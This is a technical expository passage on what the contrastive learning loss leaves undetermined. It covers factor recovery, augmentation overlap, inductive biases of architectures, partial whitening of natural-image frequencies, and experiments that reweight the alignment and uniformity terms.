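Uchiyama and colleagues tested the theory with a trained CLIP model. They measured the model's similarity between each training image and a prompt such as "A photo of pets", converted the similarities into weights as the theory prescribes, and used these weights to train a new CLIP model on 12 million image–text pairs. Partway through training, the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising pet breeds than one trained without the weights. However, to avoid numerical overflow, the team reduced the multiplier $1/\tau$ from nearly 100 to 10, so their weights correspond to about the tenth root of the ratio. The result therefore supports CLIP's ranking of images by relevance to a text, but does not show that the learned ratios have the right size.

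## Theory of what the loss leaves open: pair sampling and architecture

The ideal solution places two inputs according to how likely they are to form a positive pair. Whether this fixes the arrangement of all inputs depends on how the pairs are sampled. Under one idealised sampling rule, the loss determines every distance. Under rules closer to real augmentation, a distorted arrangement can have the lowest loss, or many arrangements can share it. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, which is the tendency of the architecture and training algorithm to favour some functions over others.

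### Recovering hidden factors

Suppose that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position, its rotation and the colour of the light, produce each image. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that minimising InfoNCE can recover such factors up to a rotation or reflection. They assume the following:

- The factors form a point $z$ on a sphere, and all points are equally likely.
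- A generator $g$ turns $z$ into an input and never turns two different points into the same input.
- The partner $\tilde z$ of a point $z$ has a probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's version of a bell curve, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps partners closer together.
- The number of negatives is unlimited, and the encoder $f$ is differentiable and flexible enough to reach the optimum.

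The proof compares two distributions. Write $h(z) = f(g(z))$ for the embedding of the input that $z$ produces. With unlimited negatives, the loss is, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one that the encoder implies:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}}{C}, \qquad q(\tilde z\mid z) = \frac{e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}$$

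At the optimum, the two distributions are equal, and taking logarithms gives

$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z + c(z)$$

Partners can land anywhere on the sphere, so $z\cdot\tilde z$ covers the whole range from −1 to 1. The left side cannot leave that range, because embeddings have length 1. If $\kappa = 1/\tau$, the offset $c(z)$ must therefore be zero, and the encoder preserves every dot product and so every distance. A map of the sphere onto itself that preserves all distances is a rotation or a reflection. (For other values of $\kappa$, Zimmermann and colleagues let the encoder rescale its output.)

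This is the strongest form of graded order, because distances between embeddings equal distances between factors. As on the ring, the order comes from the choice of partners. If we scrambled the factors but kept them evenly spread, and then sampled partners by closeness in the scrambled coordinates, the ideal embedding would reproduce those coordinates instead.

The theorem does not imply input smoothness. The ideal encoder inverts the generator, so where a large change in a factor alters few pixels, that small change in pixels must move the embedding a long way. For example, if the time on a wall clock is a factor, turning the hour hand from 3 to 9 may change only a few dozen pixels in a photograph of the room.

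Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten hidden factors and a random network with three hidden layers as the generator. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear formula can predict from the embedding. With every assumption met, the encoder reached 99.4 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the raw inputs and 99.7 per cent for a network trained directly on the true factors. $R^2$ stayed between 98.1 and 99.9 per cent when they broke the assumptions about the shape of the distributions, by using other partner distributions or factors that did not fill a sphere evenly. It fell sharply only when the data as a whole clustered more tightly than the partners of a single input, because positive pairs then look just like negative ones.

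In all these tests, however, every factor changed at least a little between partners.

### When augmentation leaves a factor fixed

Real augmentations leave some factors unchanged. For example, cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog never produces a photograph of a mug. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation to define a diversity condition. For almost every starting point, the partner must have a positive probability of falling in any region of factor space that has positive probability under the data. The von Mises–Fisher rule meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere, but a rule that holds even one factor fixed violates it.

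Let $u$ be the part of $z$ that augmentation keeps and $v$ the part that it changes, so that the two inputs in a positive pair share $u$. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that the true factors are then no longer the optimum, even up to rotation. They compare them with a map that shrinks the varying part slightly and rescales the result to length 1:

$$h_\lambda(u,v) = \frac{(u,\ \lambda v)}{\|(u,\ \lambda v)\|}, \qquad \lambda \text{ slightly below } 1$$

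For example, let $u = 0.6$ and let $v$ lie on a circle of radius 0.8, with the partner 60 degrees further round the circle. The cosine similarity of the two points is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it rises to 0.705. For small amounts of shrinking, the pull term improves in proportion to the amount. The push term gets worse, but it starts from its minimum, the even distribution, so it increases only with the square of the amount. A small enough amount of shrinking therefore always lowers the total loss.

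An unrestricted encoder can even drop $v$ altogether, which gives every positive pair identical embeddings, and spread $u$ over the whole sphere.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues saw a very similar result in training. They used five generators and a sphere with three coordinates, and trained two kinds of encoder. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. The other had a structure designed to invert the particular generator. The table gives $R^2$, first with all coordinates varying between partners and then with one held fixed.

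| Generator | All vary, MLP | One fixed, MLP | One fixed, MLP with corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Slices rotated separately | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With the identity generator, the inputs are the hidden factors themselves, so the MLP only had to pass them through unchanged. Instead it scrambled them, which gave a lower loss than the matched encoder's, 5.71 against 6.06. The temperature was 0.3 and the batch size 2,000. With that many negatives, Wang and Isola's ideal of perfect alignment and perfect uniformity corresponds to a loss of about 5.71, so the MLP had practically reached the minimum.

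Perfect alignment here means that the embedding depends only on the fixed coordinate. To cover a sphere with a single coordinate, an encoder has to wind it into a long curve. An encoder that kept the fixed coordinate in a straight line and lost the other two would have an $R^2$ of 0.33, so the measured 0.06 suggests that the MLP wound it into a curve. If so, the pull erased the varying coordinates, and the push destroyed the graded order of the fixed one. The common explanation is the opposite, that the push creates the order.

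A second experiment, with ten coordinates and a linear generator, isolates the push more clearly. $R^2$ was 0.97 when all ten coordinates varied between partners and 0.02 when one stayed fixed. It rose slowly as more were fixed, reaching 0.30 with nine, perhaps because several fixed coordinates can cover the sphere with less winding. With all ten fixed, $R^2$ was 0.03. Each positive pair was then the same input twice, which every encoder matches perfectly, so only the push could shape the embedding.

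Zimmermann and colleagues found that training was robust even though, in some tests, partners differed by only about 0.05 in each direction, so training almost never sampled distant partners. Training probably succeeded there, unlike in the failures above, because small steps in every direction still form chains of positive pairs that connect the whole space. Holding one coordinate fixed cuts the space into slices that no chain crosses, so the positive pairs carry no information about how the slices should lie relative to each other.

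#### A corrected loss

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also propose correcting the loss by drawing the negatives from the same slice as the input. The model then has to distinguish a true partner only from inputs with the same fixed factors. They prove that the true factors, up to rotation or reflection, are among the optima of this corrected loss. The loss also has other optima. On the three-coordinate sphere, for example, the slices are circles of latitude, and we can turn each circle by a different angle without changing any distance within a circle. The corrected loss stays the same, although points on neighbouring circles may end up far apart.

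The results fit this account. The correction raised the MLP's $R^2$ to between 0.60 and 0.65, except with the spiral generator, where $R^2$ fell slightly. For the matched encoders, full correction made results worse. In runs that varied the share of corrected negatives, $R^2$ for the identity generator fell from 0.99 when no negatives were corrected to 0.71 when all were. The correction is also hard to apply to real data, where nobody knows the fixed factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using further augmentations of the same image as negatives, but present the method mainly as a theoretical diagnosis.

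The matched encoders did better because their structure made the winding solutions hard or impossible to reach. They still showed some of the distortion. With the identity generator, their cosine similarities were off by 0.047 on average, compared with only 0.007 for the MLP when all coordinates varied. One would expect this from a mild squeeze, which barely affects $R^2$.

#### Real images

The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues could test only the looser prediction that architecture should matter more when augmentation varies less. They used SimCLR to train three encoders, each with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The ResNet-18 uses convolutions, which apply the same local filter everywhere in the image. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention.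 The MLP treats the image as a plain list of numbers. The team then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the classes from the embeddings.

The ResNet did best and the MLP worst with every set of augmentations, and all three encoders did best with the full set. The gap between ResNet and MLP was moderate with the full set and much larger without cropping. This agrees with the prediction, but accuracy is a weak test of it. A classifier can succeed on an embedding with badly distorted distances, and convolutional networks outperform MLPs on images for many other reasons.

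Augmentation more commonly changes some factors more than others, rather than leaving each one either fixed or free to vary. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, extend the recovery theorem to this case with a modified loss called AnInfoNCE. Ordinary contrastive training tends to lose information about style, meaning the properties that augmentation changes, and AnInfoNCE preserved more of it. But they found a trade-off between recovering style and classifying images accurately, so the embedding most faithful to the factors is not necessarily the most useful. They also note that their relaxed assumptions can still be too strong for real data, where the distribution of partners need not be Gaussian.

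### Augmentations that never overlap

In the extreme case, no augmented copy of one input is also an augmented copy of another, so each input is its own slice. The swap of the dog and mug photographs in the first section relied on this. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can go wrong in this case.

In their main example, an input is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, which makes it a corner of a 50-dimensional hypercube. The label depends only on the first 10 numbers. Augmentation multiplies the last 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1 and leaves the first 10 unchanged. Copies of different originals never coincide, because multiplying by a positive factor preserves the signs, and the signs identify the original. This is true even though the augmentation seems ideal, since it changes only numbers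 that are irrelevant to the label.

Saunshi and colleagues compared several encoders by their contrastive loss and by how accurately a linear classifier predicts the label from their embeddings, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful optimum | 4.939 | 100 |
| Spurious optimum | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer MLP, Adam optimiser | 5.039 | 74.1 |
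| The same with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

A useless encoder can have the same loss as a perfect one. Suppose one encoder outputs the first 10 numbers and another outputs the signs of 10 of the last 40. The second embedding contains no information about the label, but the two losses are equal because both encoders give all copies of an input the same embedding and both outputs are 10 random signs.

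The second encoder also has no input smoothness. Augmentation can shrink a number almost to zero, so two nearly identical inputs may have 0.001 and −0.001 in the same position, yet their embeddings are still far apart.

A linear encoder cannot extract signs, so it can give all copies of an input the same embedding only by putting zero weight on the last 40 numbers, which leaves the 10 that matter. It has the worst loss of the five encoders but almost the best accuracy. The training algorithm also affects accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the MLP's accuracy by 15 points at practically the same loss.

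#### The general argument

Saunshi and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever augmentations are disjoint. Their argument, for $N$ equally likely inputs in two equally large classes, has three steps:

1. Replace the embeddings of all copies of an input by their average. This does not raise the loss.
2. Shuffle these averages among the inputs. The loss contains every pair of inputs with equal weight, so it stays the same.
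3. Count the labellings. Shuffling can match the embeddings with the labels in nearly $2^N$ ways, and linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions can reproduce only a tiny fraction of them, even approximately. Some shuffle therefore leaves every linear classifier close to guessing.

Averaging can produce embeddings that don't have the required length of 1. For fixed-length embeddings, the proof instead swaps inputs copy by copy, which works if all inputs go through the same random operations. With 50,000 images and 128 dimensions, the proof's bound implies that some shuffle exists for which every linear classifier is wrong at least 38 per cent of the time.

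The result concerns accuracy, but its second step extends the dog-and-mug swap to a whole dataset. Every such shuffle preserves pair smoothness. But without overlap, the loss doesn't constrain graded order across different originals or whether two originals with similar pixels get similar embeddings.

### Smoothness as an assumption about the network

If the loss does not exclude the shuffled solutions, a restriction on the encoder might. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, prove that limiting the Lipschitz constant can be enough. They use a relative of the spectral loss:

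$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^{\mathsf T}] - I\big\|^2$$

The first term pulls the partners $x$ and $x^+$ together. The second pushes outputs apart by requiring the output coordinates to vary equally and independently of each other, as measured by their average squares and products.

The data in their example form $r$ equally common groups. Any two inputs in the same group are at most $\rho$ apart, and inputs in different groups are at least $\gamma$ apart. No positive pair joins inputs from different groups, and each group is itself split into many pieces that no positive pair connects. All inputs in a group share one of $m$ labels.

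HaoChen and Ma allow only encoders with a Lipschitz constant of at most $\kappa$ and give them $r$ output dimensions. If $\kappa \ge \sqrt{2r}/\gamma$, so that an encoder can change fast enough to separate the groups, then for any encoder that minimises the loss within this class, some linear formula predicts the label with a mean squared error of at most

$$2\,r\,m\,\kappa^2\rho^2$$

Two inputs in one group are at most $\rho$ apart, so their embeddings are at most $\kappa\rho$ apart, even if no chain of positive pairs links them. The second term of the loss forces the embeddings to vary, and because they can vary only a little within a group, most of the variation must be between groups. This guarantee requires the limit on the Lipschitz constant. Without that limit, if the data have $r_0$ disconnected pieces and the embedding has at most $r_0/2$ dimensions, some optimal encoder leaves every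 linear formula with an error of at least 1/2.

In this theorem, the push makes the encoder distinguish the groups, and the Lipschitz limit on the network keeps neighbouring inputs together. HaoChen and Ma assume this limit rather than derive it from the loss. To argue that the limit is plausible in practice, they cite work suggesting that weight decay and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tend to produce networks with relatively small Lipschitz constants. Neither method is specific to contrastive training.

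The conditions are also strict. With 10 groups, 10 labels and the smallest permitted $\kappa$, the bound equals $4{,}000\,(\rho/\gamma)^2$. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 therefore requires groups about 200 times as far apart as they are wide. Photographs of dogs are far less compact than that in pixel distance. The bound may be loose, but as it stands the theorem demonstrates a mechanism without explaining how real encoders behave. HaoChen and Ma also leave the InfoNCE case open.

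Other restrictions on the encoder also reduce the number of output dimensions it needs. In a version of the hypercube example with 50 numbers, HaoChen and Ma prove that a linear encoder needs only as many output dimensions as there are numbers that augmentation leaves unchanged. For unrestricted encoders, no guarantee is possible with $2^{49}$ dimensions or fewer. In another example, a short informative patch can appear anywhere in a long input. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it can treat the patch the same way wherever it appears, and it needs far fewer dimensions than a fully connected network. It places shifted inputs close together, even though they may be far apart in pixels.

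HaoChen and Ma looked for such limits in real networks by measuring how close partners can stay when an encoder has to produce $m$ uncorrelated outputs. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared distance between partners, on a common scale, rose from 0.053 with 10 outputs to 0.459 with 300 for a ResNet-101, and from 0.072 to 0.389 for a ViT. With disjoint augmentations, an unrestricted encoder could keep this distance at zero with either number of outputs. The networks apparently cannot split the data into hundreds of well-separated clusters. However, HaoChen and Ma call the measure a crude surrogate, and they computed it on test images after limited training, so part of the rise may reflect incomplete training or poor generalisation.

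### Do real augmentations overlap enough?

One defence of loss-based explanations is that disjoint augmentations occur only in toy examples. HaoChen and colleagues' earlier theory assumes that chains of overlapping augmentations connect the images within a class. If they do, the loss alone excludes most shuffles. Some evidence supports this defence. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer (an architecture that alternately mixes information across and within patches) on CIFAR-10. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, all three showed a very similar relation between loss and accuracy. Removing cropping and flipping made the differences larger.

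To measure the overlap directly, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 images in a class an augmented copy came from. It was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time on new copies, which would be impossible if the copies of different images often coincided.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that if the error rate in this task is $\varepsilon$, the leading eigenvalues of the walk along positive pairs lie within about $2\varepsilon$ of 1, as long as the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are images. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, they all exceed roughly 0.99. The exact optimum still distinguishes the corresponding functions, but the differences in loss are tiny. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee is informative only for encoders whose loss is within about $\varepsilon^2$ (here, a few hundred-thousandths) of the minimum.

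Two further experiments suggest that overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary in practice. In the first, Saunshi and colleagues kept the standard augmentations but subtracted each class's average embedding before computing the loss. With a slightly modified ResNet, this produced an encoder with a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy. The procedure is adversarial and uses the labels, so ordinary training would be unlikely to find such an encoder, but the result shows that a low loss does not rule out poor accuracy.

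In the second, they replaced 16 pixels of every augmented copy with a code computed from the original image, which made the augmentations strictly disjoint. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer learned to use the code and reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet's accuracy hardly changed, although its loss stayed far from the minimum.

Experiments on text gave similar results. Saunshi and colleagues trained three encoders on news articles about four topics. The simplest averages word vectors and ignores word order. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy with all four kinds of augmentation, despite a somewhat higher loss than the others. When augmentation deleted a random 30 per cent of the words, the transformer reached a very low loss but failed to separate the topics. When augmentation returned either the first or the second half of an article, the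 transformer and the recurrent network both failed. Both did well once augmentation could also return the whole article. This change makes overlap between different articles less likely, so greater overlap cannot explain the improvement.

The identification test is limited by the small size of CIFAR-10, since many more crops would nearly coincide among billions of photographs. A classifier trained to identify originals may also rely on faint traces that a contrastive encoder does not pick up, just as the ResNet did not use the code in the 16 pixels. Two copies that differ only in such traces are effectively the same input to the encoder. The relevant overlap is therefore between inputs that the network cannot easily tell apart, and it depends on the architecture and training as well as the augmentations.

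The same applies to CLIP. If every photograph and every caption occurred only once in its training data, we could swap the embeddings of whole image–caption pairs without changing the average loss over that data. The caption probabilities in the previous section refer to the captions that similar images would have, but a finite set of unique pairs does not define which images are similar. Repeated captions partly determine this, and the rest has to come from the encoders' tendency to give similar outputs to similar photographs and similar sentences.

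## Theory for natural images: how sensitive the ideal encoder is to fine detail

If augmented copies of different photographs never coincide, the network, rather than the contrastive loss, determines how their embeddings are arranged. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) use image statistics to compute the best weights for a network simple enough to analyse. These weights show how strongly the ideal encoder responds to coarse shapes and to fine detail, and so how smoothly its embeddings change with the input image.

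### Frequency, power and whitening

Any greyscale image is a sum of wave patterns, each alternating between light and dark in a fixed direction at a fixed rate, called its spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry fine texture such as fur or grain. The Fourier transform gives the amplitude and position of each wave, and the squared amplitude is its power. Averaging this power over a dataset gives the power spectrum $g(k)$, where $k$ is the frequency. In photographs, power is roughly proportional to $1/k^2$, so a pattern ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the power.

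Torralba and Weiss assume that the images are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same everywhere in the frame. For example, neighbouring pixels are as strongly correlated on the left of an image as on the right. In large stationary images, the Fourier coefficients of different frequencies are nearly independent, and each has a Gaussian distribution. Torralba and Weiss found that this holds approximately for most frequencies in the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

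Whitening a set of vectors means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. The name comes from white noise, which has the same power at every frequency.

### A Gaussian form of the loss

The push term of InfoNCE is hard to minimise by hand because it contains the logarithm of an average over all embeddings. For Gaussian embeddings, it reduces to a formula. Averaging $e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\tau}$ over all embeddings $v$ amounts to placing a small Gaussian bump of variance $\tau$ on each one and adding up the bumps. The result is a blurred version of the density of embeddings. If that density is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the blurred one is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma + \tau I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The loss then becomes, up to a constant,

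$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 - \tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\tau I) - \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\big)$$

where $x^+$ is the partner of $x$. Torralba and Weiss prove that this equals InfoNCE when the embeddings are Gaussian and the batch is unlimited. They don't require every embedding to have length 1, only an average squared distance of 1 from the mean. Under this constraint, the push is lowest when the embeddings are white.

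Trained embeddings are close to Gaussian, at least one coordinate at a time. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) explains this by showing that if points cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly, any few of their coordinates are nearly Gaussian. The proof that InfoNCE produces such embeddings assumes an unlimited number of dimensions and, among other things, that the similarity of positive pairs levels off during training. The paper also reports a standard test of normality on trained networks. For a ResNet-18 trained with InfoNCE on CIFAR-10, 96.1 per cent of coordinates passed, compared with 6.2 per cent for the same architecture trained on class labels. For CLIP, 96.8 per cent passed for images and 94.0 per cent for texts. DINO, an image model trained without negative pairs, reached 97.0 per cent, so coordinates can be nearly Gaussian without training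 that pushes negatives apart.

Even if each coordinate of the embeddings is Gaussian, their joint distribution may not be, and the push in the formula depends only on the covariance. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the embeddings have a perfectly white covariance even though they occupy only the two ends of each coordinate axis and leave almost all of the sphere empty. When Zhao and colleagues trained encoders with a push that matched only the mean and covariance, the excess loss from uneven coverage was 0.29, compared with 0.02 for InfoNCE.

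The ideal encoder that Torralba and Weiss derive measures power, and the power of a Gaussian coefficient has a skewed, exponential distribution, so the encoder's outputs are not exactly Gaussian either. Their solution is therefore exact for the Gaussian form of the loss but only approximate for InfoNCE. The difference seems small in practice, since ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with the two losses recognised images almost equally well.

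### Augmentations that the encoder can ignore

Torralba and Weiss begin with three augmentations. One shifts the image with wrap-around, so that whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Another changes brightness and contrast. The third is an idealised blur that deletes all frequencies above a cut-off and leaves the rest untouched. An optimal encoder with $K$ outputs picks any $K$ frequencies between zero and the cut-off, computes

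$$f_k(x) = \frac{|\hat x_k|^2}{g(k)}$$

for each, where $\hat x_k$ is the image's Fourier coefficient, and scales the resulting vector to length 1.

This encoder gives all copies of an image the same embedding. Shifting an image moves its waves without changing their power, and brightness affects only frequency zero. Scaling to length 1 removes the effect of contrast, and the blur does not change the chosen frequencies. The embeddings are also white. The power of a Gaussian coefficient has a standard deviation equal to its mean, $g(k)$, so dividing by $g(k)$ gives every output the same variance. Both terms of the loss are therefore at their minimum.

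A frequency with a hundredth of the power therefore gets a hundred times the weight. The effect on input smoothness is smaller, because the output depends on the square of the amplitude. A typical amplitude is $\sqrt{g(k)}$, so a small change $\delta$ in amplitude changes the output by about $2\delta/\sqrt{g(k)}$. At a hundredth of the power, the same small change in the image moves the output ten times as far. Torralba and Weiss also give a solution for networks that replace squaring with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This solution divides the amplitude by $\sqrt{g(k)}$, which gives the same factor of ten.

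The loss is the same whichever $K$ frequencies the encoder measures, but an encoder that measures very faint ones responds far more to tiny changes in the pixels than one that measures the strongest. These augmentations therefore do little to determine how smoothly the encoder responds to its input.

### Waterfilling

Harder augmentations determine which frequencies the encoder measures. Torralba and Weiss add random noise to the shifted image and allow any kind of blur. The noise imitates real cropping, in which a shift brings in new pixels at one edge and removes others at the opposite edge. No simple network can be completely invariant to noise, so they look for the best weights within one architecture. This network applies a layer of convolutional filters, squares the results, averages them over all positions and combines the averages linearly. Each output is therefore a weighted sum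 of the image's power at different frequencies. At the optimum, each filter can be a pure wave that measures a single frequency.

The weight of a frequency depends on how much augmentation disturbs it. Let the cost $c_k$ be the mean squared difference in power between positive partners, divided by the variance of that power across images. The cost is 0 if augmentation leaves the power unchanged, and 2 if the partners are as different as two unrelated images. (For the slow functions in the theory of the ideal solution, the same quantity was $2-2\lambda$.) Let $P_k$ be the variance that the encoder gives to frequency $k$, with all the shares adding up to 1. Multiplied by $2\tau$, the loss is

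$$\sum_k\Big[c_k P_k - \tau\log(P_k+\tau) - \tau\,\frac{P_k}{P_k+\tau}\Big]$$

and a little more variance for frequency $k$ changes it at the rate

$$c_k - r_k - r_k^2, \qquad r_k = \frac{\tau}{P_k+\tau}$$

(Torralba and Weiss print the last term of the loss with an extra factor of $\tau$, but their algorithm uses this rate, which matches the original loss.)

The algorithm, called waterfilling, starts with every share at zero. It repeatedly adds a small portion of variance to the frequency with the lowest rate until the shares total 1. The benefit $r_k + r_k^2$ starts at 2 and shrinks as the share grows.

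Suppose three frequencies have penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and the temperature is 0.1. Their rates start at −1.9, −1.5 and 0, so the first frequency gets every portion of the variance at first. When its share reaches about 0.016, its rate has risen to −1.5, and the second frequency starts to receive portions too. Their final shares are about 0.83 and 0.17, and both rates are about −0.02. The third frequency still has a rate of 0, so it gets nothing. At a temperature of 0.01, the minimum in CLIP, the first and least disturbed frequency would get 0.98 of the variance.

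### What this means for input smoothness

Torralba and Weiss describe a trade-off in which whitening favours frequencies with low power, while robustness to noise favours those with high power. The table shows this trade-off at four frequencies, with noise of average power 0.1 at each and a temperature of 0.1. If $\rho$ is the ratio of noise power to signal power, the penalty is $4\rho + 2\rho^2$. The appendix of Torralba and Weiss uses different constants, which are inconsistent between two places, but the penalty rises with $\rho$ in every version. The last two columns give the typical response to a small change in the image, relative to the strongest frequency.

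| Average power | Cost | Share of variance | Response with noise | Response without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Without noise, all four frequencies get equal shares, and the encoder responds most strongly to the faintest pattern. With noise in the positive pairs, the response rises more slowly with frequency, then drops to zero at the frequency where the noise is as strong as the signal. Torralba and Weiss call this partial whitening.

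Torralba and Weiss do not discuss input smoothness, but their formulas imply that the push tends to reduce it. The push equalises the variances of the outputs, which the encoder can achieve only by amplifying weak signals. Without noise, an encoder with more output dimensions also has to measure more frequencies, including fainter ones. Smoothness comes from the pull, and only if the positive pairs contain the right disturbances, such as noise and blur. These make faint or fine patterns differ between partners, so the encoder gives those patterns less weight or none. Changes in contrast are penalised equally at every frequency, so they do not affect the relative weights.

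Vision scientists proposed partial whitening long before contrastive training. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, argue that the retina whitens its input as much as it can while still suppressing noise. Recordings from marmoset retinas support this only in part. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found substantial whitening of natural movies in only one of four cell types.

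### What trained networks learned

To test the theory, Torralba and Weiss trained networks of the same simple design, with 256 filters of 11 × 11 pixels and 32 outputs. They used three collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and six synthetic datasets. The synthetic images were either fractal noise, which has random phases and less power at higher frequencies, or "dead leaves", which are simple overlapping shapes. Each positive pair consisted of two equal-sized crops from different places in the same image.

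On all nine datasets, the filters became wave-shaped and the networks learned partial whitening. For fractal noise, the networks responded most to a ring of middle frequencies, as the theory predicts. The filters also became wave-shaped when the two inputs in each positive pair were identical, which meant the pull had no effect, so this structure came from the push, the architecture and the images.

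In a training run on CIFAR-10 with shifted crops, the filters moved to higher and higher frequencies while the contrastive loss kept falling. Recognition accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data and then declined. Torralba and Weiss did not measure how far small changes to an image moved the embedding, but the run fits the inference that a lower loss can come with more sensitivity to fine detail. It also suggests that much of the added sensitivity was useless for recognising objects.

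Most of the gain in accuracy over an untrained network came from partial whitening. Torralba and Weiss compared the trained networks with a linear method that uses no contrastive training. It keeps the 32 strongest principal components of the images and partially whitens them. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, this method reached 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the trained ReLU networks did about as well with most augmentations. Training on synthetic images worked best when their power spectrum resembled that of CIFAR-10, as expected if the spectrum determines the weights.

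### Where the theory stops applying

The predictions failed with the strong augmentations common in practice, which combine flips, crops of varying size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes. Under these augmentations, the filters responded to small local patterns instead of extended waves, and accuracy exceeded what partial whitening achieves. Stationarity seems to matter less, since the networks still learned waves on centred portraits of celebrities, which are far from stationary. This is apparently because averaging over all positions discards the location of each pattern.

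A more serious limitation is that the theory gives no formula for the sensitivity of a deep network. Such a network can use information about how waves line up to form edges and objects, which a network with one hidden layer that measures only power does not capture.

The theory does not cover text either. If the same logic extends to CLIP, visual details that captions do not help to predict should have little effect on the embedding, and captions rarely mention fine texture. One comparison is consistent with this. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) filtered images to keep only fine detail (frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image) and trained linear classifiers on the embeddings with 16 examples per class. Averaged over 11 datasets, CLIP kept 49 per cent of the accuracy it had on unfiltered images and SigLIP 54 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for DINOv2 and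 65 per cent for DINOv3, which learn from images alone. These models also differ in their training data and losses, so the gap may not come from the captions. A linear classifier can also amplify a faint signal, so it can detect fine detail even in an embedding that moves little when the detail changes.

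## Training experiments that change or remove the dissimilar-pair term

In theory, the dissimilar-pair term spreads the embeddings out, while the choice of pairs and the network determine which inputs end up close together. Training experiments can test this by changing the term while keeping the data, augmentations and architecture the same. Researchers have varied its weight, how strongly it concentrates on the most similar negatives, and the number of negatives in a batch, and some have removed negative pairs altogether. Most of these experiments measure classification accuracy, which is only loosely related to smoothness, but several also measure pair smoothness or the effect of small changes to the input.

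### Changing the weights of pull and push

To weight the pull and the push separately, Wang and Isola replaced InfoNCE with a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}$$

Here $(x,y)$ is a positive pair and $x'$ is an independent random input. A low alignment loss means high pair smoothness. The uniformity loss is 0 for a collapsed encoder and about −3.94 for embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions.

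"Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere" reports on encoders trained on STL-10 photographs with many different weightings of two loss terms. The alignment term pulls similar pairs together, and the uniformity term spreads all embeddings apart. When alignment had far more weight than uniformity, every image received the same embedding. Accuracy also fell when uniformity dominated. The exact weights mattered little as long as their ratio stayed below about 4.

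One experiment tested the alignment and uniformity losses separately and together by continuing to train a mediocre encoder, which had been trained with InfoNCE at a temperature of 2.5. Training on alignment alone moved similar pairs closer together, but the embeddings became less evenly spread and accuracy fell. Training on uniformity alone spread the embeddings out, but similar pairs moved apart and accuracy also fell. Accuracy rose steadily only with training on both losses.

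The run with uniformity alone is the most relevant to the common explanation, because pushing embeddings apart made the space less smooth in the pair sense. The run with alignment alone is a reason not to treat pair smoothness as a measure of quality, because that encoder became both smoother and less useful.

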